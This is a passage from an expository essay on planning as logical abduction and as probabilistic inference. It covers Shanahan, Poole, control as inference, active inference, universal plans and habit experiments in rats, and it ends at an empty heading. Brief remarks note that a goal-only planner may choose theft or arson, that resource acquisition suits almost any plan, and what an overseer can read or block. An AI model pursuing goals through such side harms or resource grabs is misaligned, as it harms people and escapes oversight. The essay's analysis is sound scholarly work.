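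The best explanation can also differ from the best plan. Suppose nine out of ten people in town buy their drills at the department store, even though it is half an hour away and the DIY shop is ten minutes away with the same prices. If someone has a drill, the best explanation is that they bought it at the department store, but the best plan for getting one is to go to the DIY shop.

Some explanations can't be plans. For example, "An aunt gives the agent a drill" entails that the agent has a drill and may be consistent with everything the agent knows, so a program allowed to assume it would return it as a plan. *The Independent Choice Logic for modelling multiple agents under uncertainty* (Poole, 1997) avoids this by giving every set of alternatives an owner. Agents choose among the alternatives they own. Nature is treated as a special agent whose alternatives have probabilities.

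An example in Poole's *Abducing through Negation as Failure* (1998) shows why ownership matters. A robot goes to a key, picks it up and sets off for another place. One explanation of why it is still carrying the key later is that it reached the key, the pickup succeeded, the key wasn't slippery and the robot didn't fumble. The robot can choose to go to the key and try to pick it up, but nature determines the rest. Planning on the key not being slippery would be wishful thinking, which BOID* prevents. So the definition of planning as abduction should let the planner freely assume only its own actions. The planner has to establish everything else or weigh it by probability.

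In the 1960s, the philosopher Anthony Kenny proposed a logic of practical inference, which runs backwards from a purpose to a plan. The rules of ordinary logic never lead from truth to falsehood, and Kenny wanted rules that never lead from a plan that is satisfactory for some purpose to one that isn't. If someone has to be in London by a certain time and a particular train would get them there, they can infer that they should take that train. This is acceptable as practical inference because taking the train only has to be enough for the purpose. In ordinary logic, it would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that it has rained because the street is wet.

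Many different plans are enough to achieve the same goal. Buying the drill and then setting fire to the shop also results in having a drill, so the plan is satisfactory for that purpose, and it meets Shanahan's definition if the list of actions includes arson. Kenny accepted that a practical conclusion holds only relative to the wants considered so far, and that a further want, such as staying out of prison, can overturn it. Poole and Mackworth define a minimal explanation as one that contains no smaller explanation. Requiring plans to be minimal would rule out the fire, but would still allow stealing the drill instead of buying it. People who give a goal to such a planner therefore have to put everything else they care about into the goal, the rules or a measure of cost.

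In the 1990s, Paul Thagard and Elijah Millgram described deciding what to do as "inference to the best plan". They modelled this on "inference to the best explanation", which means accepting the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. In their account, actions and goals support each other if the actions help achieve the goals, and compete if they can't be combined. Support is weaker when a goal requires more actions. The reasoner accepts whichever combination of actions and goals fits together best, which can mean giving up a goal that conflicts with too many others.

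This provides a way to rank plans, which the logical definition lacks, and it handles several goals at once. But hypotheses are supported by observed facts, while plans are supported by what people want. Wanting a drill more can make a long trip to the shop worthwhile, but it doesn't make the shop more likely to have one.

### When the agent doesn't know enough

Agents often have to plan without knowing everything about the initial situation. *Planning with Incomplete Information* (Kakas, Miller and Toni, 2000) distinguishes safe plans, which achieve the goal in every situation compatible with what the agent knows, from weak plans, which achieve it in at least one.

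In the first example, turning on a car starts the engine if there is petrol in the tank. If the agent knows that there is petrol, turning on the car is a safe plan. If it doesn't know, the same plan is only weak. Because the agent can bring about the missing fact, it can make the plan safe by filling the tank first.

Other missing facts, such as a patient's blood type, are beyond the agent's control. In another example, injection A protects people with blood type O and injection B protects everyone else. Giving either injection alone is a weak plan, but giving both is safe. Shanahan gives his own planner an equivalent problem, and it returns no answer because it can't establish either blood type. Kakas and colleagues propose a planner that starts with a weak plan, looks for ways the goal could still fail, and adds actions to prevent them.

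A third example combines planning with explanation. A patient was healthy at time 1 and had an infection at time 4. A bite infects people with type A blood, and exposure infects people who are weak, so the patient must have type A blood or be weak. One injection protects people with type A blood and another protects people who are weak, so giving both is a safe plan. The planner must explain the earlier infection to show that the plan is safe, and it does both in one proof. Kakas and colleagues were still implementing the planner when they described it and hadn't yet studied its efficiency.

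An agent may also know that some action would work without knowing which. Stone illustrates this with a puzzle in which one of two packages is a bomb, and the agent can defuse the bomb by dunking it in water. If the agent doesn't know which package is the bomb, it can't choose to dunk only that one, but it can achieve the goal by dunking both.

QA3 had a similar problem. In one of Green's examples, an automaton has to get from a to d. Action i takes it to either b or c, and it can then reach d by action j from b or by action k from c. QA3 can prove that d is reachable, but its answer is "i then j, or i then k", which doesn't specify which action to take after i. Green added a test of the automaton's position, which changes the answer to "do i, then do j if at b and k otherwise". The automaton can follow this if it can tell where it is.

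Stone makes the agent's knowledge part of the goal. For a plan with one step, the condition is roughly

∃a K(a happens → next, K G),

where K means "the agent knows that". In words, there is a particular action about which the agent knows that, if it happens, the goal will hold next and the agent will know it. The order of ∃a and K is essential. With the bomb, the agent knows that there is a package it should dunk, but there is no package that the agent knows it should dunk.

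For longer plans, the condition applies at each step, using what the agent will know by then. An agent with a bomb detector can therefore plan to use the detector and then dunk the package it identifies, even though the agent doesn't yet know which package that will be. Stone also considers an agent that wants to open a safe but doesn't know the combination. Some number would open the safe, but the agent has no one-step plan for opening it. It does have a one-step plan for testing whether a particular number is the combination, which is to dial it.

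### Comparing the difficulty of planning and abduction

If generating a plan is just abduction, one might expect the two problems to be equally hard. Complexity theorists measure a problem's difficulty by how the time or memory needed to solve it grows with its size in the worst case. In 1994, Tom Bylander published results of this kind for STRIPS planning without variables. In 1995, Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob did the same for abduction in propositional logic, where the reasoner picks its assumptions from a given list.

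| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does a STRIPS problem have a plan of any length? | PSPACE-complete |
| Does it have a plan within a limit that grows only polynomially with the problem? | NP-complete |
| Does an observation have an explanation, given any propositional rules? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does it have one if all the rules are simple "if these, then that" rules (Horn rules)? | NP-complete |

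"Complete" means that a problem is among the hardest in its class. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Σ₂ᵖ lies between them, and most theorists believe that all three are different. If so, STRIPS planning in general is harder than propositional abduction.

The gap exists because a plan can be far longer than the description of its problem, whereas an explanation is a selection from the given list and can't be longer than that list. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that Green also gave to QA3, takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n discs, or 1,048,575 with twenty. If the number of steps is limited, a programmer can list every action at every time up to the limit and treat planning as choosing from that list.

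Uncertainty also makes planning harder. Chitta Baral, Vladik Kreinovich and Raúl Trejo showed in 2000 that finding a short plan is Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the agent doesn't fully know the initial situation and can't gather information along the way. The planner has to find a single plan that works in every possible initial situation, much as an explanation in propositional logic has to entail the observation whatever else is true.

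If the classes are different, no efficient translation can turn every STRIPS problem into propositional abduction. That doesn't refute Shanahan's account, because the event calculus isn't limited to a fixed list of times. A perfect match wouldn't have confirmed it either, because scheduling exams and packing boxes also lead to NP-complete problems without being forms of abduction. All of these are worst-case results, and many practical planning problems are much easier. Poole says that finding the best policy for an agent is computationally prohibitive even in simple settings, and he attributes this more to the problem than to how a logic represents it.

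### The task and the procedure

"Planning is abduction" can be a claim about the task or about the procedure an agent runs. Shanahan's definition describes the task, so a set of actions counts as a plan however the agent found it. For example, a program could solve the shopping problem by searching forwards from the start. It has five actions to choose from at each of five steps (two trips and three purchases), which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences. The program could simulate these until one ended with all three items. That sequence would satisfy the definition, though the program never worked out what would lead to having a drill.

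MuZero also searches forwards, whereas STRIPS and Shanahan's basic planner work backwards. In Green's pushing example, QA3 fills in the last action first, but Green notes that the order generally depends on the proof strategy and that the answer is correct either way. Shanahan describes an extended planner that breaks large actions, such as delivering a package, into smaller ones. This makes it easier to produce the earliest actions first, so a robot can stop planning before it finishes and still have something useful to do.

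An agent can even carry out such a plan without doing any inference. It might take the plan from a library whose entries all meet Shanahan's definition because a programmer reasoned correctly when writing them. So the fact that a system's plans fit the definition doesn't show how the system produced them, and that procedure affects what an overseer can read or block. A backward planner has intermediate goals, such as "be at the DIY shop", that the overseer could read or block, while a forward planner may have only predictions of what each sequence of actions would lead to.

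In *Idealized Agents Are Approximate Causal Mirrors (+ Radical Optimism on Agent Foundations)*, Thane Ruthenis suggests a closer connection between planning and explanation. People who read a news article can reason from effects back to causes by asking who wrote it, what events it describes and what set those events in motion. People who plan also reason from effects to causes, but the effects are in the future. They imagine the state they want, ask what would cause it and what controls those causes, and continue until they get to their own actions. Ruthenis hopes researchers can use this similarity to apply results about inference to planning. For example, an agent compresses its many observations into a world model, and it also has to compress the world it wants into the few actions it can take.

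Ruthenis is unsure whether this is a real insight into agency, a probably wrong model of how agents work, or just a useful way of looking at them. The essay compares maximising expected utility to making the world match a target probability distribution. One reader objected that this comparison can mislead. If the target gives one outcome 70% and another 30%, matching it would mean producing the second outcome 30% of the time, whereas an agent that maximises utility would make the first as likely as it could. Another reader pointed out that cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Similarly, an agent may be able to predict the result of any action it considers and still have no feasible way to reason back from the result it wants to an action that would produce it.

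Ruthenis also accepts that real agents take shortcuts. "Acquire resources" is a good start to almost any plan, and an agent can follow this rule without tracing how the resources will help. According to the essay, an agent that takes such a shortcut probably still reasons implicitly through the intermediate causes. That may be true of how people arrive at the rule, but including implicit reasoning makes the account too broad to show whether an agent has a planner. The habit robot's two stored numbers also reflect the causes of a quick delivery, since training set them by how long each route took. If that counts as implicit reasoning from a goal to its causes, the habit robot does it without a planner.

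## Planning as probabilistic inference

Logical abduction finds actions that would produce a goal, but it doesn't measure how likely they are to work. A probabilistic version does. The agent supposes that it has succeeded and asks which actions would probably have accompanied the success. By Bayes' rule,

p(action | success) ∝ p(success | action) × p(action).

The left side is the probability of an action given success, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term, the prior, is the probability of the action before the agent takes the goal into account.

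Suppose the delivery robot has to reach the office within five minutes, and the door on the short route is open with probability 0.4. The long route always succeeds. With equal priors, the long and short routes have weights of 1 and 0.4, so the long route gets 71% of the probability. But if the robot starts with a prior of 90% on the short route, perhaps because it has usually gone that way, the weights are 0.1 and 0.36, and the short route gets 78%. A strong habit can therefore make the worse route more probable. The usual fix is to repeat the calculation, using each result as the next prior. The short route's share then falls from 90% to 78%, 59%, 37%, 19% and 8%.

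### From goal states to rewards

*Planning by Probabilistic Inference* (Attias, 2003) treats actions as hidden variables and computes their probabilities given that the agent reaches the goal within a set number of steps. This lets programmers use any existing inference technique for planning. *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes* (Toussaint and Storkey, 2006) objects that someone has to fix the number of steps in advance, and that the most probable action sequence may not earn the most reward on average.

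Planning to maximise expected return can be translated exactly into probabilistic inference. The method rescales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and treats each one as the probability of a yes-or-no event, "reward received". It also makes the number of steps random, with longer episodes less likely, which has the same effect as discounting future rewards. The probability of the event is then proportional to the policy's expected return, so the policy that makes the event most likely also has the highest expected return. The algorithm alternates between inferring which actions are likely when reward is received and changing the policy to favour them.

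In a 100 × 100 maze where a fifth of moves did not go as intended, the algorithm found the same policies as two standard methods for all the positions the agent was likely to visit, with less computation. Toussaint and Storkey cautioned that this reduction came from using the known starting point to skip parts of the maze, which the standard methods could also be adapted to do.

In *Planning as inference* (2012), Botvinick and Toussaint proposed that brains might plan by probabilistic inference. In the version they describe, messages sent forward from the present state carry the probability of reaching each later state, while messages sent backward from the reward carry the probability of having passed through each state if the reward arrives. Combining the two shows which actions are associated with reward. Part of the appeal is that many theories of vision also rely on inferring hidden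 causes, so one kind of process might support both vision and planning. Solway and Botvinick built a neural network on this principle, and it had units that responded much like neurons recorded in monkeys choosing between juices. But Botvinick and Toussaint acknowledged that most of the work was theoretical and had not yet produced predictions that would distinguish it from rival accounts.

More recent models differ more clearly from search. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* describes a recurrent network that represents each future moment separately and settles on a whole sequence of actions at once. Such a network could decide quickly in familiar surroundings, whose layout its connections already encode, whereas sequential search is slow to decide but adapts easily to new surroundings. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* describes a model that also represents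 all the steps of a plan at once, in a level above the one that handles motor commands. Looking only for a tree of possible futures could therefore miss a learned planner inside a network.

### When inference assumes good luck

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, set out the version that researchers call "control as inference". It adds a yes-or-no variable to each time step, meaning "this step was optimal", and sets its probability to exp(reward). Supposing that every step was optimal gives

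p(trajectory | optimal) ∝ p(trajectory) × exp(total reward),

where a trajectory is a complete course of events, including the agent's actions and their results. (A positive reward makes exp(reward) larger than 1, which no probability can be, but only the ratios matter.) If the environment involves no chance, the most probable trajectory is the one with the highest reward, so inference gives the right plan.

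Chance breaks this. Suppose the robot now earns points. The long route always pays 2. The short route pays 5 if the door is open, which has probability 0.3, and otherwise pays nothing. The long route is better on average, by 2 points to 1.5. With equal priors on the two routes, the trajectories get these weights:

| Trajectory | Probability given the route | exp(reward) | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
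| Long route | 1 | 7.39 | 7.39 | 14% |
| Short route, door open | 0.3 | 148.41 | 44.52 | 85% |
| Short route, door locked | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 | 1% |

The short route gets 86% of the probability. Given that the robot takes it and everything goes optimally, the probability that the door is open is 44.52/45.22, or 98%, although the robot knows that the true figure is 30%. Levine describes this behaviour as risk-seeking, because one very good outcome can dominate the calculation even when terrible outcomes are more likely. If the robot lost 100 points when the door was locked, the short route would lose 68.5 points on average and still get 86%.

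Levine corrects this by holding the environment's probabilities fixed and optimising only the policy. The objective becomes the expected reward plus the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across actions. For a single decision, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(expected reward). The weights are now exp(2) = 7.39 for the long route and exp(1.5) = 4.48 for the other, so the long route gets a probability of 62%.

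The other 38% comes from the entropy term, and multiplying all the rewards by ten reduces it to under 1%. In the unrepaired version, the same change makes the robot almost certain to take the short route, so the optimism isn't just a result of reward tuning.

The repair reflects a difference between explaining an outcome and choosing an action. Someone who hears that the robot scored 5 points should conclude that it took the short route and that the door was open, because the score is evidence about both. But a robot that supposes, before setting off, that it will score well has learned nothing about the door. Bayes' rule treats the route and the state of the door alike, as unknowns, so the designer has to specify which of them the robot controls, as Poole's ownership rule does in logical abduction.

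The repaired calculation can still reasonably be called "inference", because Levine shows that it is a case of structured variational inference, which approximates a probability distribution with the closest match from a restricted family. But this particular restriction is used because planning alone can't change the environment, such as by unlocking a door.

People may make a similar mistake. *Separating Prediction from Goal-Seeking* (2026) argues that the easiest way to avoid dwelling on a bad possibility is to judge it improbable, which leaves people unprepared if it happens.

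An engineer who adds the entropy term to stop the agent from counting on luck also changes what the agent is trying to do. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) replaces the term with inference over whole policies, giving each a weight of exp(expected return). For the robot's single decision, this also gives the long route a probability of 62%. The methods differ when an agent can face the same choice again. In one of Tolpin's examples, one action ends the episode with a reward of 1, while the other gives no reward and may send the agent back to where it started. Inference over policies gives the useless action a probability of 27%, however likely it is to send the agent back. If that chance is 90%, the entropy method picks the useless action about 78% of the time on each visit, because the agent can collect the entropy bonus again each time it goes back.

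### Actions that are only signs of success

An agent can know all the probabilities and still choose badly if an action and a success have a common cause. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an expert stock trader who can tell whether a share is about to rise or fall. The expert buys before every rise, sells before every fall and always makes a profit. A model trained on records of these trades, without the expert's private information, correctly learns that both buying and selling are followed by profit. If someone then uses the model to trade, it buys or sells at random and predicts a profit each time, but makes one only half the time.

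The expert's purchase is evidence that the share will rise, but the model's own purchase isn't, because the model had no information about the share when it bought. The relevant quantity is therefore p(success | do(action)), where "do" means that something outside the recorded pattern sets the action. In the trading records, p(profit | buy) is 1, but p(profit | do(buy)) is 0.5 if rises and falls are equally common.

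Language models can fail in the same way. Douglas and colleagues describe a model that lacks the information to identify who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In its training text, a name like that usually came from someone who knew the answer. The model may therefore treat its own guess as evidence and follow it with sentences that support it.

*Shaking the foundations* (2021) recommends treating an agent's actions as interventions once the agent has generated them, so that it learns only from their effects. This requires a causal model or a teacher who can supply the right training signals. The problem arises only when there is a hidden common cause. If the model has access to everything that influenced the recorded actions, ordinary conditioning on them is safe, and according to the paper, many practical domains probably wouldn't suffer much.

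A model can also choose badly because it wrongly predicts its own later behaviour. In a card game that Douglas and colleagues devised, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses, so the best strategy is to pick three diamonds. But if the training records come from players who choose at random, only a quarter of those who open with a diamond win, compared with half of those who open with a heart. A model conditioned on winning therefore opens with a diamond only a third of the time. It avoids the diamond because random players usually fail to follow it with two more, even though the model itself, once conditioned on winning, would do so.

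*Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (2025) studies the same kind of agent, which conditions on a fixed goal and its current state at every step. Douglas and colleagues prove that retraining such a model on its own actions removes both this problem and the trader's, and that with enough repetition its policy approaches the best one. In the card game, the chance of opening with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9, because the records increasingly come from a player who knows what to do next. Retraining also reduced both failures in small sequence models trained on simple games.

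### Goals as predictions

Active inference, a theory developed largely by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, has no separate reward. The agent's model of the world includes its preferences as prior beliefs about what it will observe, and the agent acts to make those beliefs come true. In this theory, a robot delivers parcels on time because it expects to observe on-time deliveries.

In Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, the agent favours actions with a low "expected free energy", which is the sum of two terms. Risk measures how far the predicted observations differ from the preferred ones, and ambiguity measures how little the observations would reveal about the state of the world. Let Q(o) be the predicted probability of observation o and P(o) the preferred probability. Risk is then

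Σ Q(o) × ln(Q(o)/P(o)).

Suppose the robot's preferences put 90% on arriving on time and 10% on arriving late. A route that is on time 40% of the time has a risk of 0.75, and one that is always on time has a risk of 0.11, so the robot favours the reliable route. But a route that is late exactly one time in ten has a risk of zero, so the robot prefers it to the route that is always on time. This happens because the robot is trying to match a prediction, which is a different aim from getting as much as possible of something good. Designers can avoid the problem by putting nearly all the preferred probability on arriving on time.

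The phrase "minimising prediction error" also covers two procedures. In one, the agent turns its preferences into optimistic beliefs about what it will do and then acts to fulfil them, which amounts to ordinary choice in different notation. In the other, it chooses actions that make its future observations predictable. This could lead it to read a textbook, or to sit in a dark room where nothing happens. The risk term gives the robot a reason to leave the room, since it expects to see parcels arriving, but that reason comes from its preferences, not from predictability.

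Friston and colleagues distinguish three kinds of behaviour. Reactive behaviour responds to stimuli or keeps something at a set point without anticipating later consequences, as a thermostat does. In sentient behaviour, the agent selects actions by predicting what it will sense as a result. Friston and colleagues think insects might do this, but they define "sentient" narrowly and leave open whether it has anything to do with feeling. Intentional behaviour adds an intended end state, possibly many steps away, and they suggest mammals might have it.

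An intentional agent works backward from its intended end state to identify present moves that would make that state unreachable, and penalises them, so it needs to look only a few steps ahead. In simulations of the video game Pong, an agent without intended end states failed when the game became harder, and adding such states restored its performance. Friston and colleagues call this backward reasoning "inductive" and reserve "abductive" for inferring the policy that best explains present and future observations. Shanahan's abductive planner would count as inductive under their definitions.

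In their classification, intentional agents have planners in the full sense and thermostats don't. The classification is less helpful for trained networks because it treats model-free reinforcement learning as reactive behaviour, even though Bush and colleagues' Sokoban network developed a planner through such training.

### Whether prediction and planning are separate work

In December 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, rejected this way of merging prediction and planning. He had described getting out of bed by picturing the movement as part of a pending motor plan and letting it happen. Readers on the forum LessWrong asked whether he had taken the idea from active inference, but he hadn't. He accepted that human brains borrow some predictive machinery to send control signals, but attributed this to bad design. He considers prediction and planning very different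 kinds of cognitive work, and compared an equation that adds them together to a town sign that adds up the town's elevation, population and founding year.

One commenter agreed about an agent with a handful of hypotheses and actions, but not about one with too many actions to consider individually. Someone planning a blog post might have to decide whether to write for Alice or Bob, and whether to include a certain idea. To judge how well the post would suit Alice, the writer needs to predict whether the idea will be in it. But to decide whether to include the idea, the writer needs a plan for including it, which depends on the reader. The writer therefore predicts whether the idea will be included when choosing a reader, but chooses whether to include it when planning the content. Another participant added that this mixing of prediction and choice may be unavoidable for any intelligence,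 since an agent's own future decisions become harder to predict as the agent becomes more capable.

The card game supports part of each position. A player can't judge an opening diamond without predicting its own next two moves, so planning and prediction do depend on each other. But the conditioned model loses because it treats those moves as events outside its control and predicts them from what other players did. It needs to predict what it would choose at that point, so some of its predictions have to come from planning. The commenter's point is therefore compatible with a weaker version of Yudkowsky's, in which planning and prediction depend on each other but an agent has to keep track of which is which.

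Richard Ngo takes a more sympathetic view of predictive theories in *On Goal-Models* (February 2026). He suggests thinking of a goal as a world model that represents how the agent wants the world to be. A utility function assigns a number to every possible world, usually based on fairly simple features. A goal of Ngo's kind, such as an architect's idea of a great cathedral, is much more detailed and includes how the parts fit together, but it may not determine how bad a particular flaw would be. Ngo thinks such a goal works best when the agent is already close to it and can keep correcting course, like a rocket locked on to a target, whereas a student who wants to run a large company must first choose between plans.

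Ngo calls the idea inchoate, and the robot's two routes show one thing it would need. To choose between a certain 2 points and a 30% chance of 5, the robot must know how much each outcome is worth relative to the others, and a picture of the ideal delivery doesn't include that. A comment below *On Goal-Models* raises a related problem with predictors conditioned on winning. They take little compute to run and often do a decent job, but there may be no way to get from them the probability of reaching the goal. An overseer would then lack that probability when deciding whether to let the agent proceed.

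### What survives of the claim

*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers have used "planning as inference" for several different calculations. Some find the single most probable trajectory, which includes chance outcomes as well as actions. Others find the fixed sequence of actions that does best across the possible outcomes. But planning under uncertainty calls for a policy that can respond to events. Green's automaton, for example, can't choose its second action until it has checked where the first one took it.

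Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is also a type of inference, with its own formula, and that the more familiar types are adequate only when the environment has little randomness. The formula scores a policy by

(1/λ) × ln E[exp(λ × total reward)],

where E is the average over what might happen and λ sets the appetite for risk. At λ = 1 the short route scores 3.81 and the long route 2, so this planner would also gamble on the door. At λ = 0.1 the scores are 1.78 and 2, and as λ approaches zero they approach the true averages of 1.5 and 2. Calling planning a type of inference doesn't cure the optimism, then, but choosing the right setting does.

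Planning problems can be rewritten exactly as inference problems, and this gives planners useful algorithms, including approximate ones for worlds with far too many states to list. But choosing an action takes more than assuming success and inferring what would explain it. The agent also needs to know which variables it controls, what its actions would cause and how it will choose later.

As with Shanahan's definition of a plan, we can't tell from the formula whether a system has a planner. One robot might compute p(action | success) by passing messages through a model of the building. An engineer could get the same numbers for another robot by taking the trips in last year's delivery log that took under five minutes and counting how many used each route. The two robots will choose alike as long as the door is open as often as it was last year, even though the second has no model of the building.

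## Reaching goals without a planner

A delivery robot can reach its destinations without planning by following routes from last year's log, and simpler devices can reach goals without planning too. Each relies on some fact about its surroundings staying the same, and fails when that fact changes, even where a planner with an up-to-date model would succeed.

### Feedback and simple rules

A thermostat compares the measured temperature with the setting on its dial and turns on the heating if the room is too cold. A more advanced controller sets the heat in proportion to the gap. If each minute of heating removes a fifth of the gap, a room that starts 5 degrees too cold is 4 degrees too cold after one minute, then 3.2, then 2.56. When someone opens a window, the gap grows and the controller adds heat without needing any information about the window, because it responds to the gap whatever the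 cause.

A thermostat works only if the device it turns on warms the room. If an electrician connects an air conditioner in place of the heater, the thermostat turns on the cooling when the room is cold, which makes the room colder and keeps the cooling on. A planner whose model included the new wiring would switch the air conditioner off. But the thermostat has an explicit goal, which anyone can change by turning the dial, so a system can have an editable goal without predicting anything.

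Feedback also fails when the way to the goal first leads away from it. A robot that always moves to reduce its straight-line distance to the office will get stuck in a dead-end corridor that points towards the office.

People can find the exit of any building or maze without loops by keeping their left hand on the wall. At a dead end, the wall leads them back along the other side of the corridor, so they walk each corridor at most twice, once in each direction. With fifty corridors of ten metres, they walk a kilometre at most. They don't need a map or any memory of the route.

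The rule of keeping one hand on the wall works in every loop-free maze, but it can fail in a maze with loops. Someone who starts with a hand on a free-standing block of wall will circle the block forever. Testing the rule in a thousand loop-free mazes would not reveal this failure.

### A response for every situation

A table that lists what to do after every possible sequence of observations could reproduce the behaviour of any planner. A robot that gets one yes-or-no observation per step has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible histories after 100 steps. Filling in the table at a billion rows a second would take about 40 trillion years. Nobody can build such a table, but anyone trying to prove that behaviour reveals an agent's internal structure still has to exclude it.

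*Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) proposed a "universal plan" that selects each action based only on the present situation. A planner builds it in advance from descriptions of the available actions. The robot then checks its situation at each step and carries out the matching action. If something knocks over a tower of blocks the robot is building, the plan already includes a response to the new situation.

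In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg objected that these plans are too big however compactly a robot stores them. Suppose a robot has n independent yes-or-no sensors and only has to decide whether to act. It can face 2ⁿ situations, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible universal plans. Ginsberg calculated that g simple logic gates can form at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1) different circuits. With 100 sensors, there are so many more plans than small circuits that almost every plan needs more than 10²⁷ gates.

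This result covers typical plans, but useful plans aren't typical. The left-hand rule, for example, is a universal plan for mazes of any size and needs only a few gates. Ginsberg accepted that a plan can be compact when the sensors report something close to the answer, but he thought Schoppers had not shown that real tasks are like this. One of Ginsberg's examples was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9! = 362,880 situations. Nils Nilsson had managed it by giving the robot special sensors, including one that reported which block to move first. Ginsberg thought this put the hard part of the problem into the sensors.

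Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that activity doesn't require plans at all, and described a program called Blockhead that solves the fruitcake problem efficiently. A later proof supports Ginsberg on the general case. *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, 2000) sets three standards for how completely a universal plan covers solvable problems. It shows that a plan whose size and running time both grow only polynomially can't meet even the weakest standard, unless many complexity classes that theorists believe to be different are the same. According to *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, dropping either limit makes the problem trivial, because a plan with unlimited space can store every answer and one with unlimited time can run a planner at every step.

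Ginsberg also described a baby who keeps moving the first block while the builder fetches the second. A universal plan based on the positions of the blocks would have the robot put the first block back each time. A person would soon try something else, such as carrying both blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom. Those responses depend on facts, such as whose baby it is, that nobody would think to include in a block-stacking table.

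### Layers of reactions

Ginsberg had no objection to approximate universal plans for activities like locomotion, and Brooks's robots started with roughly this kind of activity. Most robots at the time passed information along a chain from sensing through mapping and planning to movement, and couldn't run until every link worked. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, instead built complete layers, each of which connected sensors to motors. The lowest layer keeps the robot from touching objects. The next makes it wander, and the one above sends it towards distant places that look reachable. A higher layer can override signals in a lower one, but the lower one keeps running and takes over if the higher one doesn't respond in time.

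The robot avoids obstacles by treating every point its sonar detects as a source of repulsion that weakens with the square of the distance. It adds these forces to a pull in the direction it is heading and moves according to the total. When someone steps in front of it, the total changes and the robot turns aside without having predicted a collision. But the forces can cancel. If a wall directly ahead at distance d repels the robot with a force of 4/d² and the pull forward is 1, the two balance at two metres. The robot stops there unless something pushes it sideways, even if a door is open just round the corner. Wandering might free it from a flat wall, but is less likely to get it out of a deep alcove.

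Brooks used the system to control a robot that wandered around laboratories and computer rooms. His list of higher levels included building maps, planning routes and making plans to change the world, so in 1986 he still intended to add planning later. According to the encyclopedia article *Subsumption architecture*, robots developed with this approach were at a disadvantage in detailed mapping and in learning complex actions because they lacked large memory, symbols and central control, and their system of overrides was hard to design. A programmer who wants such a robot to do a different job may also have to write another layer, because there may be no goal to edit.

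### Habits and devalued rewards

An agent can learn its responses by trial and error instead of getting them from a programmer, as the habit robot with its two stored numbers did. Animals also learn from reward, and psychologists wanted to know whether an animal works for a reward because it expects that particular reward.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food regardless of what they did. They then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) explains that the earned food was sucrose pellets and that the researchers created the aversion by injecting lithium chloride, which makes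 rats ill. In the final test, when the lever delivered nothing, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group.

Both groups had acquired an aversion, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The rats also got no food during the test, so they couldn't learn by experience that pressing now led to something they disliked. A rat that had stored only a high value for pressing would have kept pressing. These rats must have connected the lever with the pellets, but this requires predicting only one step ahead and isn't evidence of longer plans.

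Practice can remove the effect. In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton (2021) reports that rats pressing freely in long sessions can form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. They then keep pressing for a pellet they would refuse to eat. But when Bouton and colleagues rewarded pressing only during a 30-second tone, rats still responded to devaluation after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. The difference depended on whether the reward was predictable. Rats that earned a pellet during every tone formed a habit, but rats that earned one during only half the tones did not, even though the researchers matched the number of rewarded presses. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to an action once its reward is certain. An unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can make the behaviour goal-directed again,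 so the habit doesn't seem to erase what the rat knew about the outcome.

A rat that keeps pressing is harder to interpret than one that stops. Balleine and colleagues trained sixteen thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever to get a sugar solution. (Half the rats learned the opposite order.) They injected eight rats with lithium chloride immediately afterwards and the other eight six hours later, when the illness no longer produced an aversion. In the test, the rats injected immediately did less of the second action but just as much of the first. This doesn't show that the first action was a habit, because in a second experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again before the test also did less of the first action. They had apparently connected that action with the sugar all along, but hadn't yet found out that they no longer liked the sugar.

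A similar problem may affect experiments on people. In the human study by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues that Dolan and Dayan reviewed, extensive training made people insensitive to devalued food. Later researchers have had trouble repeating this. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failed attempts to produce habits in the laboratory. *The evaluation of devaluation* describes a version that used money instead of food, and the amount of training again made no difference. The paper suggests that many apparent habits come from procedures that fail to devalue the reward. Other researchers think that people form habits so quickly in these tasks that extra training has no further effect. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* suggests instead that habits may take weeks or months of repetition.

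Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used a different test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward, but it didn't detect habits either. So there is good evidence that practice can turn planning into habit in rats, at least when rewards are predictable, but the laboratory evidence in people is weak.

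### Habits that imitate planning

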